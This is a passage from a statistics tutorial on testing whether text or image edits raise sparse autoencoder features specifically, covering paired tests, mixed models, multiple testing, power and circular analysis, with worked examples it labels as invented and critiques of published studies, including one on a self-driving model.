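Activation changes vary from review to review, so a positive average can arise by chance. The researcher compares the average change with that variation to decide how much support each claim has. The comparison is simple arithmetic once each review is reduced to one number, and most mistakes come from choosing the wrong number or the wrong unit of analysis.

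### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher makes two versions of each of eight reviews, giving each review its own hedge in one version and its own neutral sentence with the same number of tokens in the other. Each entry is an average over a set of features, measured in the held-out standard deviations described earlier.

| Review | Change under the hedge | Change under the neutral sentence | Excess, chosen features | Excess, comparison features | Feature contrast |
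|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Mean** | **1.0** | **0.7** | **0.3** | **0.25** | **0.05** |
| Standard deviation | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

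The hedge raises the chosen features by 1.0 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 1.37, which strongly supports the weakest claim, that the features rise at all. But the neutral sentence raises the same features by 0.7, so only the remaining 0.3 could be specific to the hedge.

#### Paired differences

Let $D_i$ be the excess change for review $i$, averaged over the chosen features, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of these $n$ values. The standard error of their mean, which measures how much the mean would vary from one sample of reviews to another, is $s/\sqrt{n}$. Here it is $0.32/\sqrt{8} = 0.113$. The paired t-test divides the mean by its standard error:

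$$t = \frac{\bar D}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.3}{0.113} = 2.65.$$

With eight reviews, the 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the mean, from 0.03 to 0.57. The p-value, the probability of a $t$ at least this far from zero if the true mean excess were zero, is 0.033. Both calculations rely on the reviews being independent and the excess changes being roughly normally distributed.

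Pairing makes the test much more sensitive here. Reviews that respond strongly to the hedge also tend to respond strongly to the neutral sentence (correlation 0.77), and subtracting one change from the other removes much of this shared variation. An unpaired t-test treats the 16 changes as if they came from 16 unrelated reviews. It gives the same mean difference of 0.3, but $t$ falls to 1.78, the p-value rises to about 0.10, and the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.66. The unpaired tests of Ma and colleagues lost sensitivity in the same way.

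Subtraction doesn't always reduce the noise. The variance of the excess is

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \mathrm{Var}(\Delta^{T}) + \mathrm{Var}(\Delta^{C}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta^{T}, \Delta^{C}),$$

which is 0.194 + 0.034 − 0.126 = 0.103 in the example. If the two changes had been uncorrelated, subtracting the control would have raised the variance from 0.194 to 0.229. Gelman and Vákár (2019), in *Slamming the sham*, address this trade-off for repeated experiments with noisy controls. Their Bayesian model uses the data to decide how much of the control result to subtract, and they report greater statistical efficiency than with plain differences. For an edit-specific claim, though, subtracting only part of the control's effect would leave in some of the rise that a neutral sentence also causes. The full difference should therefore remain the main result.

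#### The sign-flip test

Eight values are too few to check whether the excess changes follow a normal distribution. The sign-flip test instead assumes symmetry, meaning that if the hedge has no extra effect, an excess of 0.3 is as likely as one of −0.3, and likewise for every other size. The researcher keeps the eight sizes, tries every combination of plus and minus signs, and counts how many combinations give a total at least as far from zero as the observed total.

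There are $2^8 = 256$ combinations. The sizes add up to 2.8, and the observed total is 2.4 because review 4 has the only minus sign. A positive total of at least 2.4 requires the values with minus signs to add up to no more than 0.2. Five combinations meet this condition:

- no value has a minus sign;
- only the 0.1 has a minus sign;
- only one of the three values of 0.2 has a minus sign.

Reversing all the signs gives five more, with totals of −2.4 or below. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 10/256, or 0.039, close to the t-test's 0.033.

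The number of reviews limits how small this p-value can be. With five reviews, the smallest possible two-sided value is 2/32, or 0.063, so no result could reach the usual 5% level. With many reviews, trying every combination is impractical, so the researcher can draw 10,000 combinations at random. If $b$ of them give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is $(b+1)/10{,}001$.

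The sign-flip test's symmetry assumption matters when a feature seldom responds. Suppose the hedge lowers a feature by 0.1 in 90% of reviews, relative to the control, and raises it by 0.9 in the other 10%. The true mean excess is zero, but a sample of eight reviews has a 43% chance of including none of the large rises. All eight values are then −0.1, the sign-flip p-value is 2/256, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the hedge lowers the feature on average. A t-test would also fail on such a sample, because the standard deviation would be zero. Plotting the individual excess changes helps to reveal the asymmetry, but a small sample may not include the rare large values.

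#### The bootstrap

The bootstrap, used earlier to check a ranking of features, can also give an interval for the mean excess. The researcher resamples the eight reviews several thousand times and averages the excess changes each time. The interval is the middle 95% of these averages.

For these data, the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5, while the t-test's runs from 0.03 to 0.57. The bootstrap interval is narrower because resampling eight values slightly understates their spread, and this simple version makes no further allowance for having estimated the spread from so few reviews. Its narrowness therefore doesn't make it more accurate. With a hundred reviews, the two methods would usually agree closely.

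The bootstrap is most useful for quantities without a simple formula for the standard error, such as a median or the ratio of two mean changes. Each draw should take a whole row of the table, so that a review's changes under both edits and in both sets of features stay together.

#### The feature contrast

The comparison features also rise more under the hedge than under the neutral sentence, by 0.25 on average. Subtracting their excess from the chosen features' excess in each review gives a mean feature contrast of 0.05. Its standard error is 0.068, so $t$ is 0.73 and the 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21. The sign-flip p-value is 160/256, or 0.63.

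These data therefore support an edit-specific rise, but only modestly, since there are eight reviews. They don't support a feature-specific rise, because most of the difference between the hedge and the neutral sentence also appears in the comparison features, as it would if the hedge had changed the register of the whole review. A contrast of 0.2 is still possible, however, so the data don't rule out a feature-specific rise.

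### Comparing two p-values

To show that an effect is specific to the targeted edit, researchers need to test the paired difference between the targeted and control edits. Instead, they often test each edit separately against the unedited text and conclude that the effect is specific if only the targeted edit has a significant effect, even though these tests don't compare the two effects with each other.

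In a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman compares two experiments. One estimates an effect of 25 and the other an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate has a p-value of 1.2%, and the second is only as large as its standard error. If the experiments are independent, the difference between the estimates is 15, with a standard error of $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} = 14.1$. That difference is 1.1 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be chance.

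The problem also arises when the p-values are far apart on either side of 5%. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most researchers would read as no evidence and strong evidence. They correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between the estimates is only $(2.81 - 1.28)/\sqrt{2} = 1.08$ times its own standard error.

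Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, looked for this mistake in 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 in which researchers might have been tempted to make it. In 78 of these, the researchers tested the difference correctly, and in the other 79 they made the mistake at least once. A further 120 articles in cellular and molecular neuroscience contained at least 25 cases of the mistake and no correct test. In about a third of the error cases in the main sample, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have been significant, so the conclusion would have stood.

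In one of their examples, researchers damage one of several brain areas in each group of animals, find a significant loss of memory after damage to one area but not the others, and conclude that this area has a specific role in memory. To support that claim, they need to show that the loss is larger for that area than for the others. The same reasoning applies to the feature contrast. If the comparison features in the example had been noisier, with the same mean excess of 0.25 but a standard error of 0.13, their p-value would have been about 0.10. A paper could then report that the hedge raised the chosen features (p = 0.03) but not the comparison features (p = 0.10), even though the contrast would still be only 0.05.

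Comparing p-values can mislead in the other direction too. In the table, $t$ for the change from the base review is 6.4 for the hedge and 10.7 for the neutral sentence. The neutral sentence has the smaller effect but the larger $t$, because its effect varies less from review to review.

When both edits use the same reviews, separate error bars don't show whether the two changes differ. The 95% intervals for the changes are 0.63 to 1.37 and 0.55 to 0.85, which overlap heavily, yet the interval for the paired excess excludes zero. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out that error bars on repeated measurements don't account for the correlation between them. A chart should therefore show the excess change with its own interval.

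In a recent study, Shen gave a language model evidence from SAE features about how clinical trials tend to turn out, then reversed the direction of every piece of evidence as a control. With the evidence reversed, the model's accuracy fell below its unaided level by 9.9 to 27.5 points on four prediction tasks. On the fifth, predicting whether many patients would drop out, it fell by 3.4 points, which wasn't significant. These separate results don't establish that the direction of the evidence matters less for dropout, and Shen doesn't claim that it does. Showing that would require an interval for the difference between the tasks' drops in accuracy.

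### Features that are usually zero

Most features are inactive on most texts, so a single feature's excess change may be exactly zero in nine out of ten reviews. Those reviews lower the mean excess but don't affect the sign-flip p-value, because zero stays zero when its sign is flipped. Adding reviews in which the feature is inactive in both versions therefore adds no evidence to that test.

A mean also combines two different effects, because

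$$\mathbb{E}[a] = P(a > 0)\;\mathbb{E}[a \mid a > 0].$$

An edit can make a feature active in more reviews, make it more active where it is already active, or both. Reporting the two parts separately shows which of these happened. Suppose, in another invented example, that one "uncertainty" feature gives these results in 100 reviews:

| | Active with the neutral sentence | Inactive with the neutral sentence |
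|---|---|---|
| Active with the hedge | 10 | 14 |
| Inactive with the hedge | 4 | 72 |

The feature is active in 24 reviews with the hedge and 14 with the neutral sentence. The exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 18 reviews in which the two edits gave different results. The feature is active only with the hedge in 14 of these and only with the neutral sentence in 4. If the hedge made no difference, each of the 18 reviews would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would have a two-sided probability of 0.031. There is therefore some evidence that the hedge makes the feature active more often.

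Suppose the average activation where the feature is active is 3.0 with the hedge and 3.5 with the neutral sentence. The overall means are then 0.24 × 3.0 = 0.72 and 0.14 × 3.5 = 0.49, an excess of 0.23. The mean is higher with the hedge because the feature is active in more reviews, although it is weaker on average where it is active.

That average may be lower because the hedge raised the feature just above the cut-off in several reviews where it would otherwise have been inactive, which added weak activations to the average. The lower average therefore doesn't show that the hedge weakens the feature. The two averages cover different reviews, so their difference isn't a paired effect. The researcher can compare activations in the ten reviews where the feature is active under both edits, but those reviews may be unusual. The main test should still use the mean excess over all reviews, and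 the researcher should report the two parts to explain it.

### What counts as one observation

A review of 50 tokens gives 50 activations per feature, so eight reviews give 400. They don't amount to 400 independent observations. The tokens share an author, a product and a topic, and in a language model each vector also depends on the earlier tokens. If every review has $m$ tokens and any two tokens in the same review have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ reviews contain about as much information about the mean as

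$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 400 activations are worth about 37. A test that treats them as 400 will have a standard error less than a third of the correct size. Summarising each review as one number before the test avoids the problem.

Several edited versions of one review are not independent observations. *Random effects structure in mixed-effects models* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with an invented trial of two cat foods. Over 28 days, the tester records 56 meals eaten by seven cats, and an unpaired t-test on the meals gives a p-value of 0.09. But a cat that prefers one recipe will prefer it at every meal, so these meals provide less information about cats in general than one meal from each of 56 cats would. Similarly, if a researcher writes five hedges for each of eight reviews, the 40 results come from only eight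 reviews. Averaging the five results for each review leaves eight observations, which is the right number for a claim about reviews.

Shen followed this rule when testing language models on 250 trial protocols. Each model answered three times per protocol under each condition, and Shen scored the majority answer, so each protocol counted once. Shen also resampled protocols to compute bootstrap intervals for the gain in accuracy. One model's accuracy on trial completion rose 10.1 points, with an interval from 3.6 to 16.9. Counting all 750 answers as independent would have made that interval narrower, even though there were still only 250 protocols.

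#### One hedge used many times

If every review receives the same hedge and the same neutral sentence, the result applies only to that pair of sentences, even if more reviews are added.

Psycholinguists have dealt with this problem for decades. Clark argued in 1973, as Barr and colleagues summarise it, that words and sentences differ from one another, as participants do, and that an analysis has to allow for both kinds of variation. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that tests allowing for variation only among people, or only among sentences, could in extreme cases produce false findings at least ten times as often as intended. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that social psychologists still seldom accounted for how they had sampled their materials, despite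 numerous warnings.

In an edit test, reviews take the place of people, and the hedges and control sentences are the materials. The researcher usually wants to generalise to new reviews and new ways of expressing uncertainty, so the test has to include a variety of both.

### A mixed model for reviews and wordings

A mixed model estimates an average effect while allowing it to vary between reviews and between wordings. Let $k$ number the sentence pairs, each with one hedge and one matched neutral sentence. Let $X$ be 1 for the hedge and 0 for the neutral sentence. The mean activation of the chosen features in review $i$ is then

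$$a_{ik}(X) = \beta_0 + U_{0i} + V_{0k} + (\beta_1 + U_{1i} + V_{1k})\,X + e_{ik}(X).$$

$\beta_1$ is the average excess change, the quantity under test. $U_{0i}$ and $V_{0k}$ are random intercepts, which allow some reviews and some sentence pairs to have higher activations in both versions. $U_{1i}$ and $V_{1k}$ are random slopes, which allow the excess itself to be larger for some reviews and some pairs. The model treats all four as random draws with a mean of zero and estimates how much they vary. The last term covers whatever the others leave out, such as a hedge that suits one particular review.

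Subtracting the neutral version from the hedged one removes both intercepts:

$$D_{ik} = \beta_1 + U_{1i} + V_{1k} + \varepsilon_{ik},$$

where $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the difference between the two leftover terms. The slopes remain, so they are what the analysis has to allow for. Researchers often include only the intercepts, and Barr and colleagues warn that this can lead to "catastrophically" high rates of false positives. A methods section that mentions random effects for reviews and wordings therefore isn't specific enough. It should state whether the excess could vary with both.

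Suppose the test uses $I$ reviews and $K$ sentence pairs in $N$ combinations, spread evenly. If the standard deviations of the three random terms are $\sigma_U$, $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$, the standard error of the average excess is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_U^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{N}}.$$

With invented values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, four designs with 500 combinations each give very different precision:

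| Design | Standard error for new reviews and new wordings |
|---|---|
| 500 reviews, all with the same sentence pair | 0.20 |
| 25 reviews, each with the same 20 pairs | 0.075 |
| 500 reviews, each with one of 20 pairs | 0.048 |
| 500 reviews, each with its own pair | 0.018 |

All four require the same number of encoded texts. In the first, the second term under the square root stays at $0.2^2$ however many reviews the researcher adds. An ordinary paired test on those 500 reviews would give a misleading standard error of 0.016, because it doesn't account for how much the excess would vary with other wordings. If hedges in general had no extra effect, about 87% of such studies would still find a significant difference in one direction or the other. Many of those differences would be real for the sentences used but wouldn't extend to hedging in general.

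Writing a separate pair for every review is the best of these designs and the simplest to analyse. Each observation then has a new review and a new wording, so the ordinary paired t-test accounts for variation in both, which is why it was appropriate for the eight reviews in the worked example. However, if a language model writes all 500 pairs from the same instruction, they may closely resemble one another, which would make the effective number of wordings smaller than 500.

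In the third design, the researcher should assign the 20 pairs to reviews at random. They can then average the excess for each pair and run a t-test on the 20 averages. The second design needs the mixed model because its reviews and pairs are crossed. A shortcut for crossed data is to run one test across reviews and another across wordings, and accept the effect if both are significant. Barr and colleagues report that this rule also produces too many false positives, and that the problem grows with the sample size and how much the effects vary.

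Neither approach can reliably estimate the variation between wordings from only three or four. The researcher can report the result for each wording and limit the claim to the wordings tested.

### Testing many features

The worked example averages over the chosen features, so it needs only one test of the excess. Researchers may also want to know which individual features responded. If they test 1,000 features that have no true excess, each at the 5% level, about 50 will appear significant.

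The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate, meaning the expected share of false positives among the features declared significant. With $m$ features and a chosen rate $q$, the researcher:

1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$;
2. finds the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$;
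3. declares the features with the $k$ smallest p-values significant.

Suppose five chosen features have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.033, 0.038 and 0.30, and $q$ is 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so $k$ is 4 and the first four features all pass, even though the third exceeds its own limit. The stricter Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive by comparing every p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01, so only the first feature would pass.

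The procedure's guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Features in a TopK SAE can displace one another, which may produce negative dependence. A safer alternative is the sign-flip test, in which the researcher flips the sign of a whole review for all features together and records the largest absolute $t$ across features. Repeating this shows how large the maximum gets by chance while preserving the dependence between features. Any feature whose real $t$ exceeds 95% of these maxima is significant after correction. The test again requires symmetry. Because it limits the chance of even one false positive, it will usually find fewer features.

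Searching an entire SAE requires many more reviews than testing a few named features. With eight reviews, the smallest possible sign-flip p-value is 2/256. In an SAE with 64,000 features, at least 10,000 would have to reach that minimum before any counted as significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Choosing a short list of features in advance avoids most of this multiple-testing penalty.

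Ma and colleagues describe no correction for the number of features they tested, but a correction would probably have changed very little. A feature that only just counted as responding would have a p-value of about 0.013, even after multiplying by eight to account for keeping the strongest of eight results. At least 43% of the features responded in every configuration, so the Benjamini–Hochberg limit would have been at least 0.0215, and every responding feature would have passed.

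A correction for multiple tests is necessary when any one of several results would have been enough, for example if the researcher would have reported a success with either the maximum or the mean. When a claim requires every test to succeed, running each at the 5% level is strict enough without a correction. This applies to the claim that the hedge beats all four controls, and to an edit-specific claim, which requires both a positive activation change and a positive excess.

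### Effect size

A p-value depends on the number of reviews as well as the size of the effect. In the worked example, an excess of 0.01 would be highly significant with 10,000 reviews but too small to matter for most purposes. The main result should therefore be the mean excess and its interval, in units that readers can interpret.

In the example, the hedge raises the chosen features by 0.3 held-out standard deviations more than the neutral sentence does. Another common measure divides the mean excess by the standard deviation of the excess changes, which gives 0.3/0.32 = 0.94. That would count as a large effect by the usual conventions for Cohen's $d$, but this measure mainly reflects how consistent the excess is across reviews. It would be very large even for a tiny effect if every review had an excess between 0.009 and 0.011.

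The control's rise is also easy to understand as a share of the hedge's rise. Here, the neutral sentence produces 70% of the rise that the hedge does. This ratio becomes unstable when the activation change under the hedge is close to zero, so it should be reported alongside the difference.

### How many reviews the test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a significant result when there is a true effect of a given size. To detect a mean contrast of $\delta$ at the 5% level with 80% power, a paired test needs roughly

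$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2} + 2$$

reviews, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the contrast between reviews. The added 2 is a small correction for having to estimate $s$. In the worked example, $s$ is 0.193. Detecting a contrast of 0.05 would take about 120 reviews, and a contrast of 0.1 would take about 31, since halving the effect roughly quadruples the requirement. This assumes that every new review also brings a new pair of sentences.

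With eight reviews, the power to detect a true contrast of 0.05 is only about 10%. Given the standard error found here, an estimate has to reach 0.16 to be significant, more than three times the true value, and about one significant result in twenty would have the wrong sign. Gelman, in *The Failure of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing When Studying Incremental Changes*, describes the general problem that when effects are small and measurements noisy, selecting significant results gives estimates that are too large and often in the wrong direction. Planning a new test from published effects will therefore often lead to using too few reviews.

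A better starting point is the smallest contrast that would matter for the claim. The researcher might require the chosen features to rise by at least 0.1 more than the comparison features before calling the rise feature-specific. A pilot study can then supply the standard deviation, though a very small pilot gives only a rough value. From eight reviews, the 95% interval for $s$ runs from 0.13 to 0.39, so the number of reviews needed, estimated at 120, could be anywhere from about 50 to nearly 500. A pilot of 30 or 40 reviews would narrow that range considerably.

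The researcher should fix the number of reviews before the main test. If they check the p-value after every ten reviews and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive will be well above 5%.

### Claims of no difference

A non-significant contrast may only mean that the test had too few reviews, so it doesn't show that the chosen and comparison features respond equally. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter.

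Before looking at the results, the researcher sets a margin, such as 0.1 in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one of the hypothesis that the contrast is −0.1 or lower and the other of the hypothesis that it is 0.1 or higher. If both hypotheses are rejected, the contrast is small enough to ignore. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1.

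In the worked example, the 90% interval for the contrast runs from −0.08 to 0.18. It excludes −0.1 but includes 0.1, so the test doesn't establish equivalence within ±0.1. The eight reviews therefore don't show whether there is a feature-specific rise. If the true contrast were zero, the test would need about 35 reviews to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. If the true contrast were 0.05, which is still within that margin, the test would need about 95.

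The choice of margin needs justification, because any non-significant result counts as "equivalent" if the margin is wide enough. A margin of 0.2 would have shown equivalence here, but 0.2 is two thirds of the excess in the chosen features, which few readers would call negligible.

Equivalence tests can also check whether the targeted and control edits match in fluency and in how far they move the activity vectors. The researcher should set the largest mismatch they would accept and show that the interval for the difference lies within it. Researchers sometimes conclude that the edits match because a test for a difference gives a p-value above 0.05, but with eight reviews, almost any two sets of edits would pass that check.

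## Why selected examples cannot establish specificity

The calculations so far use every review, but readers often see only two or three cases. Each case shows a text or image before and after the edit, next to a short list of features that rose. Even if the cases are accurate, they don't show whether the rise is specific to the edit or to the features.

### What one example shows

Suppose a paper prints a review in which adding a hedge raised the "uncertainty" feature from 0 to 6. This example shows only that the hedge raised that feature in that review. The rise is specific to the edit only if adding a neutral sentence raises the feature less, and it is specific to the feature only if the hedge raises the comparison features less.

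The researcher could print those numbers too, but they would still describe only one review. Both claims are about averages over reviews and wordings, including those the paper leaves out. If the excess change is 6 in three reviews and −0.05 in the other 497, the paper could print three impressive examples even though the mean is slightly below zero.

How much an example counts depends on how the researcher found it. Suppose a striking rise occurs in 30% of reviews if the effect is specific and in 1% if it isn't. A striking rise in a single review drawn at random is then 30 times as likely under the first hypothesis. But if a striking rise has probability $p$ in each of 500 independent reviews, a researcher who searches them all will find at least one with probability

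$$1 - (1-p)^{500}.$$

Suppose 500 input edits are tried and, without a specific effect, each has an independent 1% chance of producing a convincing example. The chance of finding at least one such example is 99.3%, and the chance of finding at least three is about 88%. Even if a specific effect made three such examples certain, finding them would be only about 1.14 times as likely as it would be without one.

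### How selection inflates the effect

Choosing striking cases also exaggerates the size of the effect. Suppose there is no true effect, and the excess changes are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 10 changes is then 1.54 on average, the largest of 100 is 2.51, and the largest of 1,000 is 3.24. A researcher who searches more reviews can therefore report a larger change even when there is no true effect.

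When there is a real effect, selecting striking examples makes it look larger. In the worked example, the two most striking reviews have a mean excess of 0.75, compared with 0.3 for all eight. The gap may well be wider for a single SAE feature, which is usually inactive and occasionally very active.

#### Choosing the inputs

Restricting a test to reviews of electronics narrows the claim without distorting the result. But choosing reviews by how the features responded to the edit distorts the result, and choosing them by the features' activation before the edit can too. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience in which researchers find no overall change in how often a group of neurons fires, split the neurons by their initial activity, and then report that the less active ones began firing more often.

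Choosing reviews in which a feature starts at zero creates a similar bias, because the feature's activation cannot fall. Subtracting the change produced by a matched control edit avoids this bias.

#### Choosing the edits

A researcher may also try 20 hedges and show the one that worked best. This exaggerates the typical effect even with enough reviews to measure each hedge precisely. If the true excess varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of 20 hedges will beat the average hedge by about 0.37. New reviews would confirm that this hedge has a large effect, but the effect would still be larger than that of a typical hedge. To make a claim about hedges in general, the researcher has to report all 20 or write new ones.

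### Circular analysis

The most serious problem is choosing features by how much they moved. A researcher might encode the edited reviews, list the five features that rose most, and report from the same reviews that these features respond to hedging. But every edit has five features that rise most, even if it has no true effect on any feature. Among 64,000 features with no true effect and independent normal errors, the largest rise would average about 4.3 standard errors.

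*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009) calls an analysis circular if its assumptions distort its results. Its main concern is "double dipping", or using the same data to select what to measure and then to measure it. This is legitimate only if the result is independent of the selection criterion when there is no true effect.

A brain-scan study demonstrated the problem. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels (small cubes of the scanned brain) whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. It seemed to identify both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy.

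Random numbers gave equivalent results because the researchers had used both the training and test scans to select the voxels. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers and for the task, so the apparent task effect was false. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, still significantly above chance, so that effect was real but had been overestimated.

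#### Choosing against the base and testing against the control

A second demonstration is closer to an edit test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected voxels that were more active in A than in D, and used the same data to test whether those voxels were more active in A than in B. The true difference was zero, but the test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. This happened even though the selection had passed a strict correction for multiple tests and had found a region that really was active.

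Suppose a researcher adds a hedge to product reviews, chooses the features it raises above their level in the unedited reviews, and then compares the hedge with a neutral sentence in the same reviews. Both steps use the activations under the hedge, so the selection favours features that happened to be high there. These features can look specific to the hedge even if both sentences raise them equally on average.

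Choosing features by their average rise under both edits seems safer, because it treats the hedge and the neutral sentence alike. But

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta^{T} + \Delta^{C},\ \Delta^{T} - \Delta^{C}) = \mathrm{Var}(\Delta^{T}) - \mathrm{Var}(\Delta^{C}),$$

so this selection still favours the hedge if changes under the hedge are noisier, as they were in the worked example. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe the same bias when one condition has less data than the other.

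#### How held-out data repairs it

Let $\theta_j$ be the true mean excess of feature $j$. The researcher measures $\theta_j + e_j$ in one set of reviews and $\theta_j + e'_j$ in another. Choosing the features with the largest values in the first set favours those with a positive error $e_j$. The choice does not affect $e'_j$, which still averages zero, so the second set gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen features.

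The estimate from the second set will usually be smaller than the estimate from the first. If true effects and errors both follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal variance, a feature that rose by 4 in the first set will rise by 2, on average, in the second. This drop is expected, so it is no reason to doubt the second result.

If there are too few reviews for two sets, the researcher can use cross-validation. They divide the reviews into five parts, choose the features on four, measure them on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the features must be chosen afresh each time. The researcher may choose different features in different rounds, so the combined result describes the selection procedure more than any particular feature.

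Held-out data also lets researchers decide what to measure after looking at some of the data. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, explain that researchers who record brain signals choose the time window after looking at the data because responses vary between experiments, and a window fixed in advance can miss a real difference. Similarly, a researcher may not know which layer or tokens will show the effect of a hedge. They can explore these choices in the first set of reviews, as long as they fix them before looking at the second.

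Kriegeskorte and colleagues surveyed 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They don't conclude that the main claims of all 57 papers were wrong, because the distortion may have been small or may have affected only a side result.

#### An example with SAE features

The same caution applies to *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2025). Claflin used texts that were either formal or informal and either emotional or neutral, and tested an SAE's 7,500 features for differences between the four groups. The paper highlights the feature with the largest test statistic ($F = 26.72$, $p = 2.85 \times 10^{-9}$) but does not mention measuring it again on separate texts.

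This feature's response is unlikely to be due to chance. Even after multiplying by 7,500 to correct for the number of features, the p-value is about 0.00002, provided the test's assumptions hold. But 26.72 is probably an overestimate, since it is the largest of thousands of values. Claflin also reports a comparison feature with almost no response ($F = 0.022$), but comparing the strongest of 7,500 features with one of the weakest would show a contrast for almost any set of texts. Claflin's later experiment, which changed the features' activations and measured the model's output, provides separate evidence because it didn't reuse the measurements used to select the feature.

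### The self-driving study

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) present selected examples together with aggregate results and failures. Their model plans a car's path for the next five seconds from a camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. They trained an SAE with 384 features on the vector from which the model computes its possible paths. They conclude that specific features respond systematically to changes in the scene, such as a traffic light turning red or a new stop sign.

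For each of 1,000 scenes, a vision-language model proposed at most one edit from a list of ten kinds, and an image editor carried it out. This produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. The other 385 scenes had no valid edit. The car's motion and the route were the same for the original and edited images, so any change in the features must have come from the image.

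The main text shows two edits that it calls "representative", without explaining how the researchers picked them. In one, a light turns red and the planned path changes from driving on to a full stop. In the other, a stop sign appears and the path gets shorter. Each example lists the five features that changed most, in standard deviations. Even an irrelevant edit, such as one to a shop window, would have five most changed features. If the changes in the 384 features were independent standard normal noise, the five largest would average about 2.8 in absolute size, so large values alone are weak evidence of specificity.

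#### The aggregate results

Gagvani and colleagues also ran two analyses that go well beyond the examples. In one, they combined 9,000 images with three route instructions and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variance in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. This is good evidence that the features depend on the camera image. But any difference between images contributes to these figures, so they don't show that a feature responds to traffic lights in particular.

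The other analysis covers the three edits that should make the car stop: red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. For each edit, the researchers took the features that responded most and averaged their changes over all "successful" edits. They then raised each feature directly and measured the effect on braking. The two effects had the same sign in 61% of cases, and their correlation was 0.172.

The researchers chose the features by one measurement and compared them on another, which avoids the circularity of listing the top five features. But the agreement is weak. A correlation of 0.172 corresponds to about 3% of the variance, and the paper doesn't report how many features it used. If the features were independent, a 61% match would need about 80 of them to differ significantly from 50%, and the correlation would need about 130 to differ significantly from zero. The 50% baseline may also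 be too low, since two sets of mostly positive effects will often agree by chance.

In the appendix, the researchers correlated the natural activity of 270 features on unedited scenes with braking, and compared this with the effect of raising each feature. The signs matched for 56.7% of features, and the correlation was 0.434. The analysis of edits used different features, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no indication that responses to edits predict braking better than ordinary activity does. Gagvani and colleagues call the alignment moderate. Even a perfect match would show only that features that respond to the edits also affect braking. Other edits might raise those features just as much.

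#### The failures

The appendix also shows three failed edits, which many papers would have left out. In one, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. In another, it added a pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path. In the third, it added a clear stop sign, but the planned path became only slightly shorter.

The third case is a different kind of failure, because the image was fine but the model responded weakly. The paper doesn't define a "successful" edit. If the researchers dropped edits that barely changed the path, the average change for the remaining edits would probably be too high. People who see only the images should decide whether an edit succeeded.

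Gagvani and colleagues write that the failures led them to focus on edits that make the car stop, where the link between image and behaviour was strongest. This is a reasonable way to find a promising effect, but it selects edits by their results. Measuring the effect without that selection would require a new set of scenes.

#### The control edits that were missing

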